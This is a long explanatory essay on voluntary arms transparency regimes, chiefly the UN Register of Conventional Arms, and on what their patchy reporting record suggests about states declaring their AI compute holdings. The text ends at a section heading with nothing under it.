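# Voluntary arms transparency regimes as precedents for state reporting of AI compute

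## Arms transparency regimes and the idea of declaring AI compute

A transparency regime is a standing arrangement under which states give one another, or the public, information about their military holdings or activities. Three prominent ones took shape around the end of the Cold War. Governments report their arms imports and exports each year to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms. Under the Vienna Document, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) exchange data on their armed forces and accept inspections. The Treaty on Open Skies lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. All three have since lost major participants, and states' reports are often incomplete.

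Governments now also own or rent AI compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the data centres that house them. No one has tried asking governments to declare it voluntarily, so it is unclear whether they would answer or whether their declarations would be useful. The arms regimes offer more than thirty years of evidence on how states respond to comparable requests. This evidence is a reasonable basis for a prediction, even though chips differ from tanks in important ways.

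### What transparency regimes are for

Diplomats class all three regimes as confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce suspicion between states without limiting what they may own. The term entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities (Puscas, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR)).

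The basic argument for arms transparency is that it reduces misjudgement. A government that cannot tell how many tanks its neighbour has will tend to plan for a high number and buy accordingly. The neighbour sees the purchases and buys more too. If each side publishes a figure and the other believes it, some of that buying becomes unnecessary. The UN General Assembly's *Transparency in Armaments* (1991), the resolution that created the UN Register of Conventional Arms, follows this reasoning in its preamble, which refers to "dangerous misperceptions about the intentions of States".

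The other purpose is early warning. A steep rise in the annual figures reveals a build-up while diplomats still have time to respond. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which collects the Register's reports, gives both purposes and sums them up as "transparency builds trust". That seems too simple, because an early warning is bad news. Reports from states that are not building up can reassure others, but early warning depends on reports from states that are, and those states have the most reason to stay silent.

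Neither purpose requires a limit on arms. A state in a transparency regime may double its tank fleet and still comply, provided it reports the new total. In the 1991 resolution, the UN General Assembly even reaffirmed that states have the right to acquire arms for self-defence. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that the Register implies no opposition to arms transfers, although its creators hoped that openness would encourage restraint by both importers and exporters. The absence of limits presumably made agreement easier. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 150 votes to none, with two abstentions.

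The distinction between informing and limiting is not always clear. Puscas counts "constraint" measures as confidence-building measures and cites the 1999 Vienna Document, which restricts how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state may hold within three calendar years. This limits activity, but the document does not cap the number of tanks a state may own.

The regimes also count different things. The Register deals mainly with transfers, the items that cross a border in a year, while the Vienna Document deals mainly with holdings, the stock a state owns at a given date. A declaration of AI compute would report holdings, which have been optional in the Register since 1991.

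### Three senses of "voluntary"

People describe all these regimes as voluntary, but a state's freedom is different in each.

Reporting to the Register is voluntary. The General Assembly "requested" data on transfers and only "invited" information on holdings and on weapons that states buy from their own industries, so a state that sends nothing has broken no promise. When a state does not report, it is hard to tell whether it traded no arms or preferred not to report them. A nil report, which states that there was nothing to report, removes that ambiguity.

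UNODA counts 175 states that have reported to the Register at least once, and estimates that the Register covers around 90 per cent of the global arms trade by volume. The first figure is weak evidence of regular participation, because it includes states that reported only once in more than three decades. The second depends on fairly consistent reporting by the largest exporters, since a transfer is recorded when the exporter names the customer, even if the customer does not report. Holdings involve no second state that could report them, so good coverage of transfers is poor evidence that states would report their stocks.

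The Vienna Document is politically binding, meaning that governments have committed to it but it is not a legally enforceable treaty. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) describes it as binding in this sense on all 57 OSCE participating states, and the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* also refers to "politically binding commitments". If a participating state withholds its data, the others can say publicly that it has broken its commitment, but they cannot take it to court. Russia stopped implementing the document in 2022 and remains one of the 57.

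Puscas reports that an expectation of compliance builds up around political commitments even when they are formally voluntary, and that governments have reacted sternly when a state abruptly dropped a long-standing practice. This rests on views from an internal workshop of UNIDIR specialists, so it is informed impression more than measurement. A stern reaction also may not persuade the state to reverse its decision.

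Membership in the Open Skies treaty is voluntary, but members have no legal right to take part only when it suits them. Under the text in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), each party "shall be obliged to accept observation flights over its territory", up to an annual quota. A party may prohibit a flight that breaks the treaty's rules, but it must then explain the refusal in writing to all the other parties within seven days. Members can leave the treaty, and the list of parties in the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992* shows that the United States withdrew in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021.

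A scheme for "voluntary" compute declarations could rest on a request, a political commitment or a treaty, and the choice would affect how it might fail. States that have only received a request can stop reporting without explanation. States under a political commitment can stop complying while remaining listed as members. Leaving a treaty takes a formal act, so the remaining members at least know who has left.

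### Declaring and checking

A declaration is a state's own official statement of what it holds, buys, sells or does. A check is something others can compare that statement with. Without a check, a declaration is only as reliable as the state's honesty and record-keeping. A UN expert group on security in outer space drew this distinction in 2013, in a scheme that Puscas reproduces. For every proposed measure, the group asked about implementation (who should do what, and when) and about demonstration (who could confirm that the state had done it, and how).

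States have several ways of checking a declaration:

- Mirror reporting means that two states report the same transfer separately, so that each report is a check on the other. The General Assembly built this into the Register by requesting that importers name the supplying state and exporters name the recipient. A mismatch shows that something is wrong without showing whose report is at fault.
- Inspectors can visit. The Vienna Document provides for inspections, evaluation visits and the observation of exercises.
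- National technical means are a state's own satellites and other sensors. They need no permission from the state under observation, but states differ greatly in what they can see with them.

Selective reporting, in which a state takes part in a regime but leaves out categories, items or details, is harder to catch than outright lying because every number in the report may be correct. An inspector who checks a declared base against the tanks declared there will find no discrepancy and will not learn about equipment the state left off the list.

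Open Skies fits this scheme awkwardly because it relies mainly on observation rather than declarations. An observing state flies a set route with cameras whose resolution may be no finer than 30 centimetres, and officials of the observed state may be on board. Afterwards any party to the treaty, including one that owns no suitable aircraft, may request copies of the images. The treaty's preamble lists monitoring compliance with other arms control agreements as one purpose of the flights, so states can use the images to check declarations made elsewhere.

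| | UN Register of Conventional Arms | Vienna Document | Treaty on Open Skies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year begun | Resolution in 1991; first reports due in 1993, covering 1992 | 1990; latest version 2011 | Signed in 1992; in force from 2002 |
| Members | Open to all UN members; 175 states have reported at least once | 57 OSCE states; Russia stopped implementing it in 2022 | 32, after the United States and Russia left |
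| Legal status | Request by the UN General Assembly | Politically binding | Treaty that members may leave |
| What states share | Yearly transfers of seven categories of major weapons, plus small arms; holdings optional | Data on forces, manpower and major equipment; advance notice of exercises | Images from observation flights |
| With whom | UN members and the public | The other participating states | Any party that requests copies |
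| How others check it | Comparison of importers' and exporters' reports; no inspections | Inspections, evaluation visits, observation of exercises | The flight is itself a check; both sides have access to the images |

### What a compute declaration would count

State compute is the AI compute that a government owns, controls or has reserved for its own use, whether civilian or military. It includes an intelligence agency's data centre, capacity that a defence ministry has booked from a cloud company, and a national laboratory's supercomputer if it has AI chips. "Controls" is hard to define because a government that could commandeer private data centres in an emergency already has some control over them, and honest officials could disagree about whether to include them.

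Counting is less simple than with weapons too. The General Assembly's 1991 resolution defined a battle tank by features that an official can measure: among other things, an unladen weight of at least 16.5 metric tonnes and a main gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre. Once a vehicle meets the definition, it counts as one. A bare count of AI chips would mean little, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. Analysts therefore convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a widely used model from 2022) that would have the same total performance. For each type of chip the sum is:

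number of chips × (performance of one chip ÷ performance of one H100)

A government with 10,000 H100s and 4,000 chips that are each twice as fast would declare 10,000 + 8,000 = 18,000 H100-equivalents.

A count in H100-equivalents depends on how performance is measured. Nvidia's H200 carries out about as many calculations per second as the H100 but has considerably more memory. It therefore counts as one H100-equivalent by calculation speed, but as more than one by its performance in running a large model. Two states could use different measures and publish figures that seem comparable because they share a unit, but are not.

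A rival would care about the figure because compute is one of the main inputs to AI. With more of it, a state can train larger models and run more copies of them at once, including for military work. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, named early warning systems, information gathering and reconnaissance among the areas that AI is entering. The old argument about misjudgement applies fairly directly here. A government that cannot tell how much compute a rival's armed forces have may assume they have a lot and build to match.

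Governments already act as if the quantity of AI compute matters. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later that week the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. A credible declaration might correct public guesses like this about a rival's capacity. As the restriction on rented chips suggests, a chip can be owned in one country, located in a second and used from a third, a complication that seldom arises with tanks.

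The number of chips a state has is only a rough guide to what it can do, because it leaves out the quality of the state's models and engineers. The purpose of chips is also much less clear than that of tanks, since the same chips may run weather forecasts one week and weapons simulations the next.

### No international request so far

As of early December 2026, states do not appear to have agreed on any international instrument, binding or not, for declaring their AI compute. Proposals exist, but governments have focused on other matters this autumn.

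The United States and China came closest to the subject. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to establish a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A state can use such a channel to share news of events without disclosing anything about what it owns. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, they made a commitment about conduct, agreeing, by Bessent's account, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Although a request for information is much milder than regulation, his remark gives little reason to expect Washington to propose one soon.

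Also in November, officials from ten states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes its aim as combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The declaration is a joint statement of policy in which the states do not list their holdings. China did not sign, so even an exchange of data among the signatories would leave out the rival that most worries the United States.

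CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement that left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, after opposition from large arms producers including the United States and Russia. UNIDIR was meanwhile preparing voluntary guidelines on military AI for companies rather than states.

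The Register does not fill the gap because its categories cover heavy weapons and small arms, not chips. But the 1991 General Assembly resolution that created the Register also asked the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, to find practical ways to increase openness about transfers of "high technology with military applications".

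## The UN Register of Conventional Arms: how it works and who reports

Any UN member can take part in the UN Register of Conventional Arms, and doing so takes little effort because a government only has to send in a form each year. The Register's participation figures are therefore probably the best available guide to how governments worldwide, not just those in Europe and North America, respond to a voluntary request for information about weapons.

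### From the Gulf War to a yearly request

In the 1920s, diplomats at the League of Nations debated a scheme in which every state would regularly report the military equipment most likely to cause tension, according to *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (Wezeman, George and Wezeman, 2024), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Governments tried again in the 1960s and 1970s but made no progress until the Gulf War of 1990–91, according to *Developing the UN Register* (Chalmers and Greene, 1997). Iraq had imported a large arsenal before it invaded Kuwait. After the war, Wezeman and colleagues write, there was unprecedented agreement among states that a build-up of advanced conventional weapons can be a major factor in the outbreak of armed conflict. The General Assembly created the Register in December 1991 through resolution 46/36 L. The UN first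 requested reports in 1993, for transfers made in 1992.

The European Union and Japan had pushed for the Register despite some suspicion in Washington. Chalmers and Greene, University of Bradford researchers who followed the Register closely in its early years, thought that its supporters inside the US government had failed to overcome bureaucratic obstacles to full and accurate reporting. The United States, which was the most important participant because it was the largest exporter, nevertheless reported every year in the 1990s.

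Governments started the Register with arms transfers and expected to add holdings and weapons that states buy from their own industries. A group of governmental experts has reviewed the Register roughly every three years since 1994, but reporting on both remains optional. In 1997 the experts came close to a more modest change, which would have lowered the size thresholds for artillery, warships and missiles. Egypt then insisted on adding weapons of mass destruction, while South Africa and others wanted light weapons included, and the group recommended none of these changes.

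States have since lowered two of those thresholds, from 100 to 75 millimetres for artillery and from 750 to 500 tonnes for warships, but they have kept the seven categories of major weapons agreed in 1991. Revising definitions this slowly is tolerable for tanks, which change slowly, but if a compute register did the same, its definitions would soon cover the wrong chips.

The Register's focus on transfers also means that a state that imports all its heavy weapons discloses nearly everything it acquires, while a state with a large arms industry can leave most of its purchases unreported. UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022) counted only four states that volunteered figures for purchases from their own industries in 2021. States were more forthcoming about their holdings in the 1990s. Chalmers and Greene's *The UN Register of Conventional Arms* (1999) counted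 32 that declared them in 1998, about a third of those reporting.

### One reporting year

UNODA begins each yearly cycle by sending a letter to every member state's mission in New York. Its latest letter, dated 18 February, asked for data on 2025 by 31 May, which gave governments 102 days (UNODA, 2026). Most of the work in each capital is collecting the data. An official has to obtain figures from several agencies, sort the items into categories and get the information released.

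The categories cover weapons that states considered indispensable to offensive operations. Wezeman and colleagues summarise the definitions, which appear here in shortened form:

| Category | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | Armoured vehicles of at least 16.5 tonnes with a main gun of at least 75 mm |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Vehicles that carry four or more infantry soldiers, or that have a weapon of at least 12.5 mm or a missile launcher |
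| Large-calibre artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers of at least 75 mm |
| Combat aircraft | Armed aeroplanes, with or without a crew |
| Attack helicopters | Armed helicopters, with or without a crew |
| Warships | Armed ships and submarines of at least 500 tonnes, and smaller ones whose missiles or torpedoes have a range of at least 25 km |
| Missiles and launchers | Missiles and rockets with a range of at least 25 km, their launchers, and portable anti-aircraft launchers; other ground-to-air missiles do not count |

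Since 2016, under the "seven-plus-one" formula, the UN has requested figures on small arms and light weapons and strongly encouraged states to send them. These go in a separate section of the form and do not count as a full category.

The definitions leave room for interpretation, so officials in two countries may classify the same vehicle differently. UNODA encourages states that are unsure to report more rather than less. States can easily follow this advice because the Register sets no legal standard that over-reporting would break.

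For each category, the official enters the number of items and the country they came from or went to. A state that buys 10 tanks of one type and 15 of another from the same supplier may enter 25 tanks. The official can also use optional columns to describe the items and add comments, such as whether they are second-hand or meant for the police.

A state's description of the weapons it reports can matter more than the number. For 2021, Malaysia reported six attack helicopters from the United States and named the type, so other governments could tell they had fairly limited capabilities. It also reported 48 missiles from Norway but described them only as surface-to-surface. Wezeman and colleagues had to use other public sources to work out that these were probably Naval Strike Missiles, an advanced long-range weapon for attacking ships and land targets.

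States gave more of this detail during the 1990s. France first named the types of weapon it exported in 1996, the United Kingdom in 1997 and the United States in 1998. Chalmers and Greene counted 13 reporting states that gave no types in the Register's first year and only four in its sixth. They expected states that still withheld types for their holdings to disclose them eventually. No rule had changed, so example and peer pressure seem to explain part of the shift, at least among states that were already taking part.

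A government that traded nothing in the seven categories should send a nil report. Viet Nam did so for 16 of the 23 years on which it reported. Many governments in this position seem to send nothing. To make reporting easier, UNODA now lets a state that expects no imports or exports tick a box to submit a rolling nil report, which stays valid for three years.

Most states are supposed to report through a secure website, though UNODA also accepts forms by email. The reports, including late ones, then appear in a public online database. The UN Secretary-General has also compiled each year's reports into a single document, and the one published in July 2025 runs to 157 pages (United Nations, 2025). In its 2026 letter, UNODA told governments that it would publish their submissions in the database, and linked this to a wider UN effort to improve how it produces such reports.

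### How many states report

Participation rose for about a decade, then fell substantially, and has recently partly recovered. The available counts do not all measure the same thing, so the table gives the counting rule for each.

| Date of the count | What it covers | States reporting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 1993 | Reports on 1992 transfers | 82 | Chalmers and Greene |
| Mid-November 1998 | Reports on 1997 transfers | 95 | Chalmers and Greene |
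| About 2002 | One year's reports | More than 120 | UNIDIR |
| End of August 2022 | Reports on 2021 transfers | 40 | UNIDIR |
| November 2023 | Average for transfers in 2012–21 | 28 per cent of members, or about 54 | Wezeman and colleagues |
| After the end of 2024 | Reports submitted in 2024 | 71 | UNODA |
| After the end of 2025 | Reports submitted in 2025 | 75 | UNODA |

Late reports are one reason to be careful with these numbers. In 1998 the total was 93 in early September and 95 in mid-November, and two more reports arrived over the following months. The low figure of 40 is also an early count. UNIDIR made it three months after the deadline and warned that it would be the lowest on record only if it did not change. The average of about 54 for 2012–21 includes late reports, so it is a fairer baseline for judging the recovery.

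Sources also differ in how they date the reports. A report that a state submits in May 2022 describes transfers made in 2021, and some sources file it under 2022 and others under 2021. Two figures that seem to describe different years may therefore come from the same set of reports.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, obliges its parties to report their transfers in almost the same format as the Register. Since 2022, they have been able to tick a box on the treaty form that lets UNODA turn their treaty report into a Register report. Eighteen states agreed to this in the first year. UNODA does not say how many of the 75 reports in 2025 arrived this way, so some of the recovery may come from this option rather than renewed interest in the Register.

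Even so, the decline has partly reversed. Seventy-five reports is well above the average for the previous decade, but it represents only 39 per cent of the UN's 193 members. In the Register's first year, 82 states reported, when the UN had fewer members.

The group of states that report has always changed considerably from year to year. Chalmers and Greene found that in 1998 five states reported for the first time and 13 returned after missing the previous year, while 11 dropped out. They estimated that about 80 states reported regularly. Many of the occasional reporters were small countries with little or no arms trade, and all five first-time reporters in 1998 submitted nil reports on transfers. A change of about ten in the yearly number of reports may therefore reflect the diligence of such countries more than attitudes to openness.

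### How much of the trade the reports cover

The Register's coverage is considerably better when measured by share of the arms trade than by number of states, which gives Kiribati the same weight as the United States. SIPRI estimates that 15 countries each exported more than $100 million worth of major weapons in 1997. About half of the UN's members sent no report that year, but 13 of these 15 exporters did. The other two, China and Moldova, accounted for less than three per cent of world exports.

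Coverage of large exporters remained high when participation collapsed. UNIDIR found in 2022 that each of the 20 largest exporters of the previous decade had published information on its exports through the Register or the Arms Trade Treaty. Together they accounted for 98 per cent of the volume of international transfers. Only a handful of them had published such information thirty years earlier. This evidence is limited, since it does not mean that all 20 reported every year or reported everything.

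Importers have a worse reporting record than exporters. Only five of the ten largest importers reported for 1997. Taiwan, the largest, is not a UN member, so the UN does not ask it to report. Arab League states mostly did not report in the 1990s, giving as their reason that the Register left out weapons of mass destruction. Exporters reported deliveries to nine sub-Saharan African countries in 1997, but of these, only Cameroon submitted a report itself.

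The exporters' reports filled many of these gaps. In 1997 they listed 484 tanks and 1,463 armoured combat vehicles going to the Middle East and North Africa, where hardly any government was reporting its own imports. So the Register can give a reasonable picture of arms imports into a region whose governments rarely report, as long as the large exporters keep reporting.

### The United States votes for the Register and leaves it

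Twice as many states voted in 2025 to renew the Register's yearly call for data as had reported to it that year. The General Assembly adopted the renewal, resolution 80/28, on 1 December. The vote was 150 to none with 25 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

States' votes on the resolution do not always match their reporting. Myanmar voted for the draft in committee, although Wezeman and colleagues found in late 2023 that it had never sent a report. Viet Nam did not vote for the 2022 version of the resolution but later reported.

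The committee voted on 4 November 2025, and the United Nations published each country's vote. The United States, China and Russia voted for the text as a whole, though the United States abstained on one paragraph of the preamble. No state voted against the text. Of the 25 states that abstained, 19 were members of the Arab League, including Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

On 7 January 2026, nine weeks after that vote, Donald Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The order, published in the US government's official gazette as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), followed a review of all international organisations that Trump had launched in February 2025. It gives the same reason for leaving every body on the list, that taking part is contrary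 to US interests, and contains no specific complaint about arms reporting. The Register seems to have been included as part of a general withdrawal, which may explain why US diplomats had supported it a few weeks earlier.

The Register has no members, so it is unclear what withdrawing from it means. The order defines withdrawal from a UN entity as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities to the extent permitted by law". States participate in the Register by sending reports, so in practice the United States would stop sending them. It remains a member of the UN, and the General Assembly asks all members for data. A later president could resume reporting by having an official fill in the form, without a Senate vote or the consent of other states, which would be much easier than rejoining a treaty.

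The loss could still be serious while it lasts. The United States accounted for around half of all exports reported for 1997. Egypt and Saudi Arabia were among its biggest customers then, and neither sent a report. If neither the United States nor the recipient reports a delivery, the Register will have no record of it. Researchers would probably still learn of most such deliveries, since SIPRI has found for decades that open sources reveal the bulk of major transfers for most states. But other governments would no longer have an official American figure to cite in talks.

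### China and the Taiwan footnotes

China stopped reporting in 1998 because the United States had begun to include arms deliveries to Taiwan in its reports. In 1997 China objected that these deliveries were "neither legitimate nor transfers between sovereign States" and asked for such entries to be deleted from future editions. The next US report again listed deliveries to Taiwan, in a footnote: 30 tanks, 60 F-16 combat aircraft, nine attack helicopters and 248 missiles, all delivered during 1997. The UN printed the footnote as received and added that it was expressing no opinion on the legal status of any territory.

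China reported in each of the Register's first five years, but in 1998 it submitted no report and made clear that this was a protest. It had argued early on that the Register's requirements were almost too burdensome and even a potential threat to its security, but Chalmers and Greene concluded that it left because of Taiwan, not because of the disclosure itself. The timing supports this conclusion, since China had recently become more open and in 1997 had for the first time named the type of aircraft it was importing.

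Chalmers and Greene accepted that the Taiwan Strait was one of the most likely places for a war, which made transfers to Taiwan the kind of information the Register was for. They also pointed out that France had left its 1997 deliveries to Taiwan out of its report. These included 24 Mirage fighters and three frigates, and by one estimate made up 62 per cent of French arms exports that year. Still, they advised that if suppliers had to choose between listing Taiwan in the Register and having China in it, they should choose China. Suppliers should publish sales to Taiwan elsewhere, for example in reports to their own parliaments. That is probably right for a regime that depends on large participants, but it leaves a gap in one of the most dangerous places.

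China has since returned. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China "participates actively" in work related to the Register, which does not commit it to reporting every year. A compute register could face the same dispute if it recorded where chips came from, because Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips.

### What officials in South East Asia said

The American and Chinese governments were unusual in making their decisions public. Most states that stop reporting give no reason. To find out more, Wezeman and colleagues approached the governments of South East Asia in 2023. Reporting in the region had been strong, with an average of 61 per cent of states reporting each year between 1992 and 2001. That average fell to 18 per cent for 2012–21, well below the world average.

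Only Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore replied, on condition that the researchers did not attribute particular views to any of them. Singapore had reported for 29 of 31 years, while Malaysia had submitted no reports for 2013 to 2020 and the Philippines none for any year after 2008.

The officials mostly described administrative problems. The request usually comes in February and the deadline is in May, which leaves little time to coordinate several agencies, some of which release information on their own schedules. When staff move between departments, their replacements may not know why their government originally supported the Register, or why it reported in some years and not in others. Some interviewees said individual colleagues had made a personal effort to keep the reports going, which suggests that a country's participation can depend on one or two people.

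South East Asian officials also said that the Register's focus on transfers played no part in whether their states reported. This focus falls heavily on their states because they import most of their weapons, and the officials agreed that this was unbalanced.

These accounts are credible, but they do not explain the decline very well. Governments faced the same May deadline for their reports on 2002, and nine of the region's 11 states sent one. Civil servants presumably changed jobs then too. It seems more likely that reporting lost priority, so officials were stopped by ordinary obstacles they had once overcome. The UN's expert groups have also raised this possibility, citing fatigue and a lack of political will to report to an instrument that does not address many states' most pressing security needs. The officials who fill in the form may not be the best people to judge whether reporting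 still matters to their ministers.

Better administration might still help in countries that are willing to report. Wezeman and colleagues recommended that UNODA send its request as early as October, offer training to small groups and set up a help desk for quick questions. UNODA has since published its step-by-step guide in French and Spanish as well as English. In 2026 it still sent the request in February, but it named two officials whom governments could contact for help.

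## What states leave out of their UN Register reports

A government that reports every year can still keep most of its arsenal out of the Register. It can omit its stocks and its purchases from domestic industry, which the General Assembly has never pressed states to disclose. It can also omit imports and exports that the Assembly has asked states to report.

### Requested and merely invited

In 1991 the General Assembly requested data on transfers but only invited information on holdings and domestic purchases. The invitation was to apply until the Register was developed further, which suggests that the Assembly meant to make it a request later. It has not done so. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), the letter that opened this year's reporting, quotes the current wording, which calls on states "in a position to do so" to provide this information "voluntarily". All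 reporting to the Register is voluntary, so governments can safely read "voluntarily" here as a sign that nobody will press them. Each government also decides for itself whether it is in a position to report.

*Transparency in Arms Procurement*, a SIPRI paper (Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman 2020), examines the 43 reports that states sent for 2018. Of these, 23 covered only transfers, 11 covered transfers and holdings, two covered transfers and domestic purchases, and seven covered all three. In total, 18 states declared holdings and nine declared domestic purchases.

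Only 12 of the 18 states described the weapons they held. The rest gave only a number for each category, which can hide large differences between the weapons counted. Wezeman (2003), in *The Future of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms*, pointed out that the entry "warship" could at that time mean a landing ship of 750 tonnes or an aircraft carrier 60 times as heavy.

Fewer states declare holdings than in the past. Chalmers and Greene counted 32 in 1998, and a group of governmental experts that reviewed the Register for the United Nations (2016) counted 25 in 2015. But the share of reporting states that declare holdings rose from about a third in 1998 to 42 per cent for 2018. Fewer states now report at all, but those that still do don't seem to have become more secretive about their stocks.

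Reporting of domestic purchases has fallen much further. An average of 21 states a year provided this information in 2008–11 and ten in 2012–15. In UNIDIR's early count for 2021, only four did.

Nine of the 12 states that described their holdings for 2018 belong to the OSCE, whose members already exchange such data under the Vienna Document, so sending it to the UN as well takes them little extra work. The other three were Argentina, Australia and Japan. There is therefore very little evidence that states will publish detailed accounts of their stocks if they have not already agreed to share them with their neighbours.

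### Comparing exporters' and importers' reports

Mirror reporting makes it possible to check the data on transfers. Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf (1993) did this for the Register's first year, 1992, in the SIPRI study *Arms Watch*. They counted 159 entries on export forms, treating each as one transfer, then added 33 transfers that appeared only on import forms, for a total of 192.

For each transfer, they looked for a corresponding entry from the other state. They counted a match if the two entries clearly described the same deal and the numbers were within 15 per cent of each other. For example, France reported sending 26 artillery pieces to Singapore and Singapore reported receiving 24, which counted as a match.

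| Result of the comparison | Transfers | Share of all 192 |
|---|---|---|
| Both states reported the transfer and the numbers matched | 51 | 27% |
| Both states reported it but the numbers differed | 17 | 9% |
| The other state took part in the Register but left this transfer out | 73 | 38% |
| The other state did not take part | 51 | 27% |

Both states took part in the Register for 141 of the transfers, and their reports matched for only 36 per cent of these. This is a poor result, given that the test was fairly generous and both governments had chosen to report.

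The match rate is even lower by number of weapons, at 12 per cent, largely because Brazil reported exporting 50,328 rockets to Saudi Arabia, which sent no report. If Saudi Arabia had confirmed them, the rate would have been about 80 per cent. The study's most favourable figure is that 90 per cent of tanks were verified, but this includes tanks in transfers where the two states gave different numbers. Only 329 of the 1,733 tanks, or 19 per cent, were in transfers that matched.

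A mismatch between two states' reports can be hard to explain. The United States reported exporting 492 tanks to Greece in 1992, but Greece listed only 347 (214 M-60A1s and 133 M-60A3s). Laurance and colleagues did not establish the cause of the 145-tank gap, which is 29 per cent of the American figure. The same two governments agreed exactly on 72 howitzers and 150 armoured vehicles that year, so general carelessness does not explain the gap very well.

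The exporter gave the higher figure in most of the 17 transfers where the numbers differed. Random mistakes should go in both directions, so there was probably a systematic cause. One possibility is that the exporter counts tanks when they leave and the importer counts them when they arrive. The two would then disagree about any tanks in transit at the end of the year, and the exporter's total would be higher in a year when deliveries were rising.

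Pakistan's report shows how large this effect can be. China and Pakistan both reported a transfer of 97 tanks for 1992, but Pakistan noted that only 64 had arrived that year and that the other 33 came in early 1993. If Pakistan had counted only the tanks that arrived in 1992, a third of them would have seemed to be missing.

The cause is clearer in a case involving warships. The United States reported sending one warship to Greece in 1992, while Greece reported receiving seven, under lease. Wezeman later explained that until 2002 the United States did not report most of the weapons it leased or lent, because it did not regard a lease as a transfer of title. This very probably explains the difference between the two reports.

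### Comparing reports with other sources

Mirror reporting cannot reveal a transfer that both the exporter and the importer leave out. In 1992 Switzerland delivered PC-9 training aircraft to Thailand, Brazil delivered Tucano trainers to Colombia, and Czechoslovakia delivered L-59 jet trainers to Egypt. None of the six governments listed these deliveries. Laurance and colleagues knew of them only because SIPRI compiles its own database of arms transfers from public sources.

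The Register's definition of combat aircraft covers aircraft equipped to deliver weapons, and armed forces in Iraq, Guatemala and Myanmar had used PC-9s and the similar PC-7 in combat roles. The governments may still have thought that trainers did not count. If exporters and importers interpret a definition in the same narrow way, their reports will agree even though both omit the weapons.

Both the Register and SIPRI's database had omissions. For 1992, SIPRI listed 447 combat aircraft and the Register only 270, but the Register listed 1,625 armoured combat vehicles and SIPRI only 618. Some of these gaps reflect differences in what each source counts, but the rest include deliveries that researchers had missed, particularly of land weapons, which are hard to track in public sources. China reported sending 106 artillery pieces to Iran, and Bulgaria reported sending 210 to Syria. There had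 been no public record of either transfer before these reports.

Later checks by SIPRI have found similar problems. Wezeman identified at least 85 of the 192 import and export entries for 2001 as second-hand equipment, but only Jordan reported that weapons were used, in one entry. Whether weapons are second-hand matters a good deal for judging military strength. In 2020 Wezeman and colleagues reported that states were still omitting important information. Some omissions were clear because the exporting or importing government had published the missing details elsewhere. They also found that states occasionally listed more weapons than other sources suggested.

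### Secrecy, definitions and mistakes

Laurance and colleagues found no evidence that any government had cheated in the first year, and thought they could explain every discrepancy in other ways. Those explanations may be wrong, and UN officials are not in a position to find out. According to Wezeman, they could ask a government to check its report only if it contained an obvious error, such as an item in the wrong category. They could not ask why its figures differed from its trading partner's.

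Researchers can nonetheless establish or make a good guess at the cause in some cases:

- **Definitions.** Germany reported exporting a submarine to South Korea in 1992, because the parties had signed the papers that year. South Korea did not report it. The submarine was still on sea trials in the Baltic and the North Sea in early 1993, flying German colours. Each government had a reasonable view of when the transfer took place, and the UN lets states use their own criteria.
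- **Mistakes.** A foreign ministry often has to rely on figures from customs or the defence ministry, neither of which it controls. When a government leaves out a delivery that it has announced elsewhere, poor coordination seems more likely than secrecy. Errors also lead to over-reporting: Malta listed patrol boats that were almost certainly too lightly armed to count.
- **Deliberate omission.** France's failure to list its 1997 deliveries to Taiwan was probably a political choice. Other governments have been open about what they left out. In its first report, Russia stated that it had excluded transfers to Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Belarus, which were part of the division of the former Soviet forces.

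The best evidence that states withhold information for security reasons comes from the 2016 group of governmental experts. In its report to the United Nations, the group noted that security concerns sometimes led states to submit incomplete returns, and said this was acceptable because reporting is voluntary. The group did not name the states or estimate how often this happened.

Researchers can therefore show that some omissions are deliberate, but not how many. The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Researchers find omissions by comparing reports with public information, so they are most likely to notice missing weapons that were never very secret. A transfer that both governments worked hard to conceal would probably not appear in either source, so innocent omissions likely make up a larger share of known cases than of all cases.

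### The complaint that importers disclose more

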